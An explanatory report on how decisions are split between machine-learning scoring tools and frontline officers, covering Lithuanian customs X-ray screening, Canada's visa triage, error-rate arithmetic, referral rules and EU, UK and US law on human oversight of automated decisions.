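# Dividing Decisions Between AI Tools and Frontline Officers

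## What frontline officers decide and where a tool can enter

Frontline officers are public employees who examine goods, premises, applications or people and can act on what they find. They include customs inspectors, airport baggage screeners, visa officers, health inspectors and benefits caseworkers. Most have more cases than they have time for, and their agencies increasingly give them software, usually built with machine learning, that scores cases, sorts them or flags some as suspicious. Agencies normally say that the officer still decides. How far this is true in practice depends on which part of the work the software has taken over.

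### The four steps of a case

An officer handles a case in four steps. *Selecting* means choosing which case to look at, such as a restaurant, a suitcase or a visa application. *Examining* means gathering evidence about it. *Judging* means deciding what the evidence shows, and *acting* means doing something with legal or practical force, such as seizing goods, refusing a visa or letting a truck through. For example, a health inspector chooses a restaurant, measures the temperature of the fridge, concludes that the food is unsafe and closes the kitchen.

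A tool can enter at any of these points, and where it enters affects how likely officers are to notice its mistakes. An inspector on site may notice if the tool misreads a fridge thermometer, but if the tool leaves the restaurant off the day's list, nobody visits or learns what a visit would have found.

Lithuania's customs service, for example, guards part of the European Union's external border and X-rays trucks and railway wagons that cross it. According to *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, the service has around 1,000 X-ray images a day to analyse when all its border posts are open. One train can have about 60 wagons, and analysts get up to 30 minutes per train, or about 30 seconds a wagon.

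Analysts used to spend much of that half-minute on clerical work. They compared wagon numbers, documents and scanning dates by hand to check that each image belonged to the right declaration, and looked through poor images to decide which to retake. Railway scanning posts used software from different manufacturers, which identified wagons differently. A matching error could send inspectors to the wrong wagon while the risky one continued uninspected.

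The service now uses a system called DIRVA, which the Lithuanian company Novian built for it. The contract notice in TED (2023), the EU's register of public tenders, gives 30 October 2023 as the date of the deal. Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report* lists the system among that year's completed work. When a scanner takes an image, DIRVA opens a case and runs a fixed sequence:

1. It checks whether the image is usable and, if not, gives the reason for a rescan.
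2. It identifies the type of vehicle, distinguishing nine categories of railway wagon as well as road vehicles, and picks an algorithm suited to that type.
3. It extracts the wagon number from the image, compares both sides of the wagon where it can, and matches the number to a customs declaration.
4. It analyses the cargo, produces a risk score as a percentage and draws a box around any suspected undeclared item.
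5. It ranks the vehicles by risk.

An analyst at headquarters then decides whether to rescan and whether a physical inspection should follow. The inspection results go back into DIRVA, where they can help evaluate and retrain the models.

The four steps run twice here. In the first round, the service selects a vehicle for scanning, the analyst examines and judges the image, and the action is an order to inspect. That order is also the second round's selection, after which officers open the wagon, judge what they find, and seize it or let it go. DIRVA does nearly all the clerical part of examining in the first round and a fair amount of the judging, since a percentage and a box on the image already amount to an opinion about the cargo. In the second round, it supplies little more than the right wagon number and a place to look.

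Indian Customs divides a similar job differently. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes a central risk system that selects which consignments to scan, so software is involved before there is an image. Several models then analyse the image. One tests whether the load looks as uniform as the declared goods should, another locates objects, and another checks for discrepancies in weight. Officers receive the models' results while they read the image using their own expertise, and mark it "suspicious" or "not suspicious". In Lithuania, an analyst also uses the ranking to see which image to open first.

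### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers were already describing such divisions decades ago. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and treated automation as a matter of degree. Their work produced a ten-level scale, which runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the person. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed applying the scale separately to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. A single rating for a whole system hides the differences between its functions. DIRVA, for example, sits near the top of the scale for reading wagon numbers, around the middle for ordering inspections, where it recommends and an analyst chooses, and at the bottom for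 the inspection itself.

Most agencies use a cruder vocabulary and speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the first two terms a usable definition, based on what happens if the person does nothing:

- A human is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate.
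- A human is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can stop or change them. Here the comparison is with a switch.
- A human is *out of the loop*, for a given case, if nobody can step in before the decision takes effect.

An officer is in the loop if a container stays at a port until the officer releases it, and on the loop if the container leaves after twenty minutes unless the officer holds it. These arrangements are adjacent on the ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux point out that this break between approval and veto appears on the scale as just one more increment. Yet when the officer is busy with another container, the first rule keeps this one at the port and the second lets it leave.

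The definitions apply to each decision separately, so the same person can be in the loop for one decision but not for another. DIRVA's analysts are in the loop for inspections, because nobody opens a wagon on the software's output alone. Whether they are also in the loop for letting a wagon through depends on the working rules. They are if an analyst must look at every image before the train leaves. But if the half-hour can run out before anyone opens the low-ranked images, those wagons go through by default, without an analyst's decision.

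Putting a person at the right point in the process doesn't guarantee useful checking either. A mandatory signature puts a person in the loop even if they sign routinely, and Baum and Laux add that effective oversight also takes ability, information and authority. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather not use the phrase "in the loop" for deployed decision systems. They trace it to control engineering, where a loop carries sensor readings one way and commands back the other, and they find no such return path in a system that decides cases. Inspection results do flow back into DIRVA, but they improve later analyses and give nobody control over the wagon now at the border. Wilson and colleagues are right that a learning loop of this kind is not designed for oversight. The phrase is still useful as shorthand if the writer names the decision and says what happens when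 the person does nothing.

### Why officers cannot check everything

Lithuanian Customs counted 582,630 vehicles crossing the country's border with Russia and Belarus in 2025. It X-rayed 101,728 of them, or about 17%, including every loaded freight vehicle coming in. On the railways it X-rayed 76,846 of 161,758 incoming freight cars, a little under half. At the end of the year it had 1,397 officers and 370 vacant posts across the service.

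X-raying a container also takes less work than opening it. Opening one can mean unloading it, which takes officers' time and delays a trader who has usually done nothing wrong. Customs offices commonly open between 1% and 5% of imports.

A hypothetical port receives 10,000 consignments a day, of which 200 are illicit, and its officers can open 300. Opening everything would require more than thirty times that capacity, and 98% of the effort would go on lawful goods. If the officers pick their 300 at random, they can expect to find six illicit consignments and miss 194.

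### Measuring the tool

Now give the port a tool that flags suspicious consignments. It flags 80% of the illicit ones and, by mistake, 5% of the lawful ones. A day at the port then looks like this:

| | Illicit | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The table gives four measures. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are violations (200 of 10,000, or 2%). The *hit rate* is the share of violations that the tool flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of lawful cases that it flags (490 of 9,800, or 5%). *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are violations (160 of 650, or about 25%).

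With $b$ for the base rate, $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate, the relation between them is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.02}{0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.25.$$

The tool's flags are wrong three times in four, although many people would expect a tool with an 80% hit rate to be right about 80% of the time when it flags something. Lawful consignments outnumber illicit ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. If smuggling fell to 20 consignments a day, the same tool with the same two error rates would flag 16 illicit consignments and 499 lawful ones, and its precision would drop to 3%. A supplier's figures from a test set in which half the images contain contraband are therefore a poor guide to precision at a real border. Officers on shift experience low precision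 as a long run of false alarms, which can change how they treat the next flag.

The tool also flags 650 consignments, more than twice the 300 that the port can open. If officers open 300 of the flagged consignments at random, they will find about 74 illicit ones, about twelve times as many as they would without the tool. Another 126 will get through, including 40 that the tool misses and 86 that it flags but officers don't have time to open. To reduce the flags to 300 without missing any more illicit consignments, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.4%. Otherwise, the port needs a way to rank its cases or divide them into bands.

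Agencies use terms differently, which can be badly misleading. Utpat and colleagues report a higher "hit rate" for India's system and define it as the share of AI predictions that lead to finding an irregularity, which is precision in the terms used here. For the port's tool, one definition of "hit rate" gives 80% and the other gives 25%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly, is misleading at a base rate this low. The port's tool classifies 9,470 of 10,000 consignments correctly, which is 94.7%. A rule that cleared every consignment would catch nobody and still be 98% accurate.

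A yes-or-no flag also discards information, since some flagged consignments are far more suspicious than others. A tool that scores each case from 0 to 1 preserves these differences. Such a score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequency, so that 20% of all consignments scored 0.2 turn out to be illicit. Managers can use calibrated scores to plan inspections. If the 300 top-ranked consignments have an average score of 0.4, officers who open them should find about 120 violations, and a far lower count suggests that something is wrong.

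A tool can rank consignments well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. If every score were halved, the order would stay the same and officers would open the same 300 consignments, but the forecast of finds would also be halved. A tool that gave every consignment a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated at this port but wouldn't help officers choose what to open. A displayed percentage, such as DIRVA's, counts as a probability only once someone has compared the scores with inspection results.

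### Why accuracy does not settle who decides

Suppose a supplier offers the port a better tool, with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate. It flags 180 illicit and 196 lawful consignments, so precision nearly doubles, to 48%. That improvement alone does not justify having officers open every consignment the tool flags and no others.

There are still 376 flags for 300 openings, so somebody has to choose which 76 to let go. Error rates are not enough to make that choice, because they count every violation equally. In November 2025 Lithuanian officers stopped a truck with 498 kg of heroin, the largest heroin shipment ever seized in the country. A hit rate counts that truck the same as a van with a few undeclared cartons of cigarettes. Whoever sets the tool's threshold is, knowingly or not, making a policy decision about how many such vans to risk missing in order to catch one such truck.

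Officers may also know things that the score leaves out. Lithuanian Customs reports that 81% of its cigarette-smuggling cases in 2025 came from criminal intelligence, which a score computed from an X-ray image doesn't include. The figure shows that even a good image reader, whether a person or software, has only part of the evidence, though it doesn't show that officers read images better than software does.

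Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combinations tended to do worse than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the AI, and better when it was not, so a better tool can leave the pair further short of what the tool would achieve alone. The studies covered decision systems in general, not customs officers at work. The comparison is also demanding, since a pair can do worse than its better member and still do better than the officer alone.

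That result may well justify removing the officer from a decision once the tool is good enough, if the question is narrow and has a quick, reliable answer, such as whether an X-ray image is too blurred to use. The case is much less clear for the decision to open a container, because the port's 300 openings depend on priorities and intelligence as well as on the image. The port would need to know which consignments its officers get right and the tool gets wrong, and whether the officers can recognise those cases when they meet them. Hit rates and false alarm rates don't provide that information.

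## When a tool supports an officer and when it replaces one

An agency that keeps its officers in a decision still has to arrange the work so that they can change the result. A tool *supports* an officer who has a real chance of reaching a different result. It *replaces* the officer if the result would be the same whoever sat at the desk. Four tests separate the two:

- *Authority*: the officer may decide against the tool's output as freely as in line with it.
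- *Information*: the officer has evidence about the case beyond the score, such as the documents, the X-ray image or the goods themselves.
- *Time*: the officer can examine that evidence before the decision takes effect.
- *Record*: over many cases, officers have sometimes decided differently from the tool.

The four tests apply to each decision separately, and a tool has to pass all of them. An officer who may overrule a score but sees only the score has to guess, and an officer with a full file but ten seconds to read it is hardly better off. An agency can promise authority, information and time in a manual, and the record is a check on whether officers have them in practice.

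### What a record of agreement shows

Suppose officers depart from the tool's output in a share $d$ of cases. The chance of seeing no departures at all in $n$ cases is

$$(1-d)^n.$$

For $d = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this comes to about 5%. A departure rate of 1% is therefore still barely plausible after 300 agreements in a row, while even a rate of 0.1% is hard to believe after 3,000.

Officers who always agree with a tool may still be checking its output. If the tool reads wagon numbers almost perfectly, they will rarely have reason to disagree. Constant agreement is much harder to excuse when three out of four flags are wrong, as at the port.

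An overall departure rate can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a tool at a benefits office passes 900 claims and marks 100 as suspicious. Caseworkers depart from it 50 times, always by refusing a claim it passed. Their 5% departure rate looks healthy, but they refused all 100 claims the tool marked as suspicious, so its output determined the result for those claimants. An agency should therefore count departures separately for each kind of output. These counts don't show whether the departures improve decisions, since officers who overruled a tool at random would also pass the record test.

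### A consignment nobody chose and a refusal signed in seconds

The port's tool leaves 9,350 consignments a day unflagged, about 40 of them illicit. If officers open only flagged consignments, the rest leave the port without anyone having considered them. They leave because the tool didn't flag them, even though the agency might say that nobody decided anything about them. No officer is involved in their release under any of the four tests.

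The port left most consignments unopened even before it had a tool. The tool changed how the port chooses which ones to open. If officers used to choose by reading the declarations, the tool has taken over a judgement of theirs. It has not replaced any officer's judgement if the port used to choose consignments at random.

The port could partly restore the tool's supporting role by letting officers choose, say, 30 of the 300 consignments it opens each day from those the tool did not flag. Officers would need access to the declarations and time to read them. They would then help decide what is opened each day, although nearly all the unflagged consignments would still leave the port unopened.

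An officer's name on a refusal doesn't prove that the officer reviewed the application. Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive of refusal reasons that carried exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, and he doubted that anyone had reviewed the file in substance. The matching timestamps are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish that he is right, because they show only when the system saved something. An officer could have read the file for ten minutes before clicking. Some refusals also need only seconds, for example when a compulsory document is missing.

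Averages are no easier to interpret. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, points to internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. An average of two minutes could mean one minute on each of the easiest 80% of files and six on each of the rest, or two minutes on every file. To apply the time test, an agency would have to measure how long officers had the evidence open in the cases they refused. A decision fails the test if an officer takes seconds to conclude that an applicant would not leave the country, because that conclusion depends on weighing bank statements, family ties and travel history.

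### Canada's visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) runs one of the best-documented systems of this kind. The system sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which most visitors from countries without visa-free travel need.

The system began in 2017 as a pilot for online applications from China, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, in which the law firm Meurrens Law draws on records released under access-to-information law. The pilot sorted applications into tiers by risk, approved the lowest tier automatically and sent the medium and high tiers to officers for review. In 2018, IRCC extended it to all online applications from China and added India. Meurrens Law calls the Indian stage a pilot, while IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, dates use in both countries from 2018.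 In January 2022 the department updated the two models and added a third for all other countries. It has since built similar tools for family sponsorship and some work permits.

The sorting uses two sets of rules. In the China model, as Meurrens Law describes it, IRCC's Beijing office wrote the *officer rules* from statistics, industry trends and past cases. Software then produced the *model rules* by searching old applications for combinations of characteristics that had reliably led to the same outcome. It arranged them as a decision tree, a series of either-or questions in which each path ends in one class. An application then goes through these steps:

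1. The system checks the application against the rules. One sign of a routine file is that Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years.
2. If the file qualifies as routine, the system approves the applicant's *eligibility*, meaning that the applicant meets the requirements for the visa.
3. An officer then checks *admissibility*, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision.
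4. If the file does not qualify, the system sorts it by complexity and sends it to an officer, who assesses eligibility as well.

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) adds that the department sends a certain percentage of automatic approvals to full human review to check that the system works as intended. It also reports that eligibility assessments of simple files are 87% faster, but that figure doesn't show whether the approvals were right.

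IRCC's system is easy to confuse with Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that displays many applications on one screen and helps officers write refusal notes. IRCC says Chinook contains no AI and doesn't recommend decisions. Much of the public argument and several of the court cases are about Chinook.

The four tests give different answers for different parts of one application:

| Decision | Who settles it | Result |
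|---|---|---|
| A routine applicant is eligible | The tool, though an officer may reopen the question | Replacement |
| Any other applicant is or isn't eligible | An officer with the file | Support, if there is time to read it |
| The applicant is admissible | An officer | The triage tool plays no part |
| The file joins a particular queue | The tool | Replacement |

IRCC correctly states that officers always make the final decision on an application, but they don't make every finding within it. IRCC's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies* lists "making some positive decisions on routine cases" among its technology's uses.

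The department also doesn't show deciding officers the triage rules or the system's analysis of a file. This protects against deference, because officers can't defer to a score they never see. But they also can't notice errors in the analysis or knowingly depart from it. Someone else has to compile the record by comparing the tool's sorting with officers' decisions afterwards.

### Automating only the favourable decisions

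IRCC's tools can approve eligibility but cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. There is a good case for this limit. An applicant who is wrongly refused may miss a wedding or a job and has to contest the decision from abroad, while one who is wrongly found eligible still has to get past an officer, who can reopen the question if something looks wrong. People also rarely need an explanation for a decision in their favour, so limiting a tool to approvals makes the duty to give reasons easier to meet.

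A tool that decides some cases can also give officers more time for the rest. Suppose an office has 1,000 applications and five minutes of officer time for each. If the tool approves eligibility for 400 of them, the same staff have more than eight minutes for each of the other 600. If managers cut staff hours instead, officers have no more time for a difficult file than before.

The argument works only if approvals are checked later and a wrong one does limited harm. At the port, the decision favourable to the importer is to release the goods, but a wrong release could let through a truck full of heroin and seriously harm others.

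Even where those conditions hold, a tool that never refuses applications can influence refusals. Suppose officers reading all 1,000 applications would refuse 200, none of which are among the 400 the tool approves automatically. All 200 are then in the officers' pile of 600, so the share they would refuse rises from 20% to 33%. The applicants are no less deserving and the tool has made no recommendation on their files, but officers can infer from the lack of an automatic approval that a file is more likely than average to warrant refusal.

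IRCC evidently sees this risk, because it trains officers that the lack of an automatic approval is no reason to refuse. The training addresses that direct inference, but it may do less about how months of difficult files shape an officer's sense of a typical applicant. Moayyed argues that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file carries a high-risk flag, but also reports seeing risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. Such language could be rare because IRCC's policy is to hide the system's analysis, or because officers are influenced and don't write it down.

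*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the system from the applicants' side. The University of Toronto researchers compared IRCC's official impact assessment and an outside technical review of the model with 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which call for a written explanation. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The technical review praised the decision tree as transparent and suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

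On the forums, people tried to work out what the department wanted from them. One described a friend who declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for a planned four-hour layover in Canada. An officer refused the transit visa, citing insufficient finances. Others compared waiting times or asked whether a US visa would speed things up. Das and colleagues conclude that the documents make the system understandable to auditors but not to applicants. They also argue that the benefits are uneven, because routine files move faster while the people with the most at stake keep waiting.

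The conclusion about understanding is convincing, but it is based on a small part of the material. Only about 5% of the posts were in the groups that dealt directly with temporary resident visas, and people who post about a visa are probably more likely than most to have had trouble with one. The argument about waiting is based on the system's design, not on a comparison of waiting times. Automation could also shorten the wait for complex files by freeing officers to read them, as IRCC intends. The study also did not measure whether triage changes the chance of a refusal. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has yet examined whether the system produces uneven outcomes.

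The automatic approvals that IRCC diverts to full review would be a place to start. If officers refuse a noticeable share of those files, routine applicants are getting approvals that similar people who fall just outside the rules may not get.

Applicants have little chance of raising the issue themselves. The lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to contest how the triage classified their file, and that the records they can access contain no simple note of whether triage played a role.

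The courts have not filled this gap. In *Luk v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), William Luk, who had no lawyer, challenged the refusal of his study permit in Federal Court. He argued that an "inanimate object" had made the decision and that nothing proved that the initials "KL" in the file belonged to an authorised officer. Justice Aylen found no evidence that anyone had used AI or an algorithm to decide the application, and added that such assistance would not, on its own, have made the procedure unfair, because fairness depends on the procedure followed and the reasons given.

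Lawyers often cite *Luk* for the second point, but the court didn't need that point to decide the case, and the visitor-visa triage doesn't handle study permits. The judge relied for that point on a 2023 ruling, *Haghshenas*, in which the applicant had challenged the use of Chinook, as Fasken's *Federal Court affirms the assistance of artificial intelligence* (2023) recounts. *Mehrara*, decided later in 2024, also concerned Chinook. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applicants after *Mehrara* may learn "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision. But the court still required the officer to engage with the evidence, as Law360 Canada notes.

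Judicial review of this kind is useful against a refusal that an officer signed in seconds, because the reasons are likely to be thin. It is much less useful against sorting by the tool, because an applicant has to show that the tool affected the decision, and the file doesn't record what the tool did.

### What the law requires

Legislators have drawn the line between support and replacement in several places. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency could try to avoid the rule by having an official sign whatever the software produces.

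The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. The agency would not reveal how it weighted the factors behind her score. It said it only supplied information and its business partners made the decisions.

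The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". If scoring did not count as a decision, the CJEU reasoned, nobody could give the applicant an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to explain and the bank would not know how the score worked. Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

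This ruling comes close to making the record test a legal rule. The court looked at what usually happened after a low score, and it ruled against the arrangement even though the bank was formally free to lend anyway. The ruling is relevant to any agency that buys risk scores from a supplier and nearly always follows them.

Still, the ruling concerned private lending, and part of its reasoning depended on there being three separate parties. The court did not decide how to treat a score that one public agency both produces and uses, or how often a user must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly". The GDPR protects people and their personal data, so it has little bearing on a company's container.

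The EU's AI Act regulates the tool. Under Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on such output;
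- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

These provisions match the authority and information tests well. They address time only indirectly, through a general requirement that oversight be effective and suited to the risk. The article does not require anyone to show that officers ever disagree with the tool.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it separately. But this requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the officers who might act on a false match work in those fields.

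None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow setting up of national authorities. The preamble also describes a grace period for types of system already on the market, which lasts as long as their design stays the same. An agency therefore has to check both the Annex III list and the age of its tool to know whether and when Article 14 applies.

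Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law used to ban such decisions with narrow exceptions, but since 5 February 2026 has permitted them subject to safeguards. An agency may now let software make many significant decisions alone, but it must inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

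The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted an interpretation of "meaningful" human involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should have the authority and discretion to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. They have to be involved in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the person was involved.

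The draft is the closest of these official texts to the four tests. It is stricter in one respect, since it calls for involvement in each case, whereas the record test depends on disagreement across many cases. It doesn't cover how often reviewers disagree with the system. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and the wording could still change.

The ICO's reading would also cover some sorting. For example, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) treats hospital software that ranks incoming patients by urgency as automated decision-making if nobody is meaningfully involved. If ranking patients is a decision, ranking visa applicants can presumably be one too, at least where a place in the queue determines whether someone arrives in time for a birth or a job. Limiting automation to favourable outcomes would not avoid the rule either, because the draft counts approving a visa, as well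 as refusing one, as a decision with legal effect.

In the United States, the main federal rule is M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office that the White House (2025) announced in April 2025. It imposes extra safeguards on "high-impact" AI. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the memorandum's definition, which covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with legal, material or similar effects. The safeguards include impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

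*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this definition to keep several tools out of the high-impact class. The memorandum presumes such tools to be high-impact, but DHS argues its staff don't rely fully on the output. One is a surveillance tower that scans the border, assesses whether a moving object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS says the tower only reports what it has detected. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

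Froude argues more broadly that people can't judge independently once they have seen an AI system's output. This goes too far, because an officer can't forget a witness statement either, and by the same reasoning nearly every tool would be high-impact. The memorandum supports a narrower objection. Its phrase "a principal basis" allows for other bases, so a decision can rest mainly on a tool's output even when a human reviewer takes part. A reviewer's presence alone should therefore not remove a tool from the high-impact class.

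For the tower, the four tests apply separately to the arrest and to the decision to send agents. The arrest may well pass, because an agent at the border can see and question the person first. The decision to send agents is more doubtful. A log of how many alerts agents ignored, and what else they knew at the time, would be better evidence than either side's description of the tower.

### Responsibility without control

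Agencies that keep an officer in the process usually also hold that officer accountable. IRCC says its trained officers make all refusals and "remain accountable for outcomes". This is reasonable if the officer controls the outcome, but otherwise the officer may take the blame for a choice that someone else built into the system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish drew the idea from accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where the person at the controls was the easiest to blame. The same can happen to a border officer whose name is on the file.

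Canada's automatic approvals are a possible example. The system approves a routine applicant's eligibility, and an officer who has not seen its analysis checks admissibility and approves the visa. If the visitor overstays, the file shows that the officer approved the visa. The officer could have reopened eligibility, but only after noticing something that the process gave no particular reason to look for.

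At the port, no officer could have stopped the 40 illicit consignments that the tool missed, because no officer was shown them. Whoever chose the tool and set its threshold should answer for those. Another 86 got through because the tool flagged more consignments than the port could open, and the managers who set that capacity should answer for them. Officers can fairly answer for which flagged consignments they chose to open, provided they had time to look at them.

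Fear of blame can also reduce the recorded disagreements that the tests look for. An officer who releases flagged consignments at random will be right three times in four, and one who has examined the image should do better. But when a release turns out to be a mistake, the log shows that the officer ignored a warning. An officer who opens a lawful consignment because of a false alarm has only wasted some time, and probably nobody will ask about it. A cautious officer will therefore follow the tool even when the evidence points the other way.

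Removing officers' responsibility would make their signatures meaningless. It would be fairer to give mistakes made by following the tool the same scrutiny as mistakes made by overruling it. The ICO's proposed record of human involvement could help if it included what evidence the officer had open and for how long. It could expose an officer who signed without reading and protect one who had only forty seconds and no access to the file.

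## Tiered outputs: which cases the tool settles and which go to an officer

A *tiered output* sorts cases into bands, each with its own procedure. At a port, the bands might be clear, refer to an officer, and inspect. Canada's visa triage also has tiers, but none of them refuses anyone. *Referral* means sending a case to an officer instead of letting the tool settle it, and the technical literature calls it deferral. Three bands need two cut-offs, one more than a yes-or-no flag. Where the cut-offs are set determines how many cases officers see, and which ones.

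### Putting a price on mistakes

The oldest rule for referral comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machine recognition of written characters in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs a fixed amount $c$. If the tool's best answer has probability $q$ of being right, giving that answer costs $1-q$ on average. Referral is cheaper when

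$$1-q > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < 1-c.$$

The tool should answer only if its confidence is at least $1 - c$, where $c$ is the penalty for referring a case and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state this rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. With $c = 0.1$, the tool has to be at least 90% sure. If $p$ is the chance of a violation, it clears cases with $p$ of 0.1 or less, marks those with $p$ of 0.9 or more as violations, and refers the rest to an officer. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, the tool never refers a case, because the more likely of the two answers is right at least half the time.

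Chow's rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is a long way from the truth at a port. Suppose opening a consignment costs 50, counting officers' time and the trader's delay, and missing an illicit one costs 5,000. Suppose also that opening always reveals what is inside. Leaving a consignment closed then costs $5{,}000p$ on average, and opening pays when

$$5{,}000\,p > 50, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1\%.$$

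Opening a consignment costs less on average than leaving it closed when the probability that it is illicit exceeds the cost of opening divided by the cost of missing. If opening costs 50 and missing an illicit consignment costs 5,000, the cut-off is 1%. At a 2% probability, leaving the consignment closed costs 100 on average, twice the cost of opening it. Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$ would still clear it, because it is 98% likely to be lawful.

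The 5,000 figure is a policy choice. The cut-off rises to 10% if a missed consignment costs 500, as a few cartons of cigarettes might, and falls to 0.01% if it costs 500,000. A port whose tool scores drugs and cigarettes separately can use a different cut-off for each.

### Referring only what officers do better

Neither calculation includes the officer's skill. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, as if officers were equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example of the problem this causes. A model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

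The same can happen with cargo. Suppose a tool and the port's officers classify X-ray images of three kinds of load with these success rates:

| Cargo | Tool is right | Officer is right | Officer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Textiles | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Frozen food | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

A rule that refers everything below 80% confidence sends all three to officers. Referring the frozen food makes the results worse, and it is the cargo about which the tool is least sure. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the most accurate rule, if officers' time is free, is to refer a case $x$ when

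$$\Pr(\text{officer is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y \Pr(y \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of the tool's best answer.

With unequal costs, the comparison is between three amounts of money. Suppose it costs 10 for an officer to read a file and its image, and the officer then orders an opening for 50% of illicit consignments and 5% of lawful ones. The average costs are:

- *clear*: $5{,}000p$;
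- *open*: $50$;
- *refer*: $10 + p\,(0.5\times 50 + 0.5\times 5{,}000) + (1-p)(0.05\times 50) \approx 12.5 + 2{,}522p$.

Clearing is cheapest when $p$ is below about 0.5%, opening is cheapest above about 1.5%, and referral is cheapest only in the narrow range between them. Referral adds little here because the officer misses half the illicit consignments and the port can open the container for 50.

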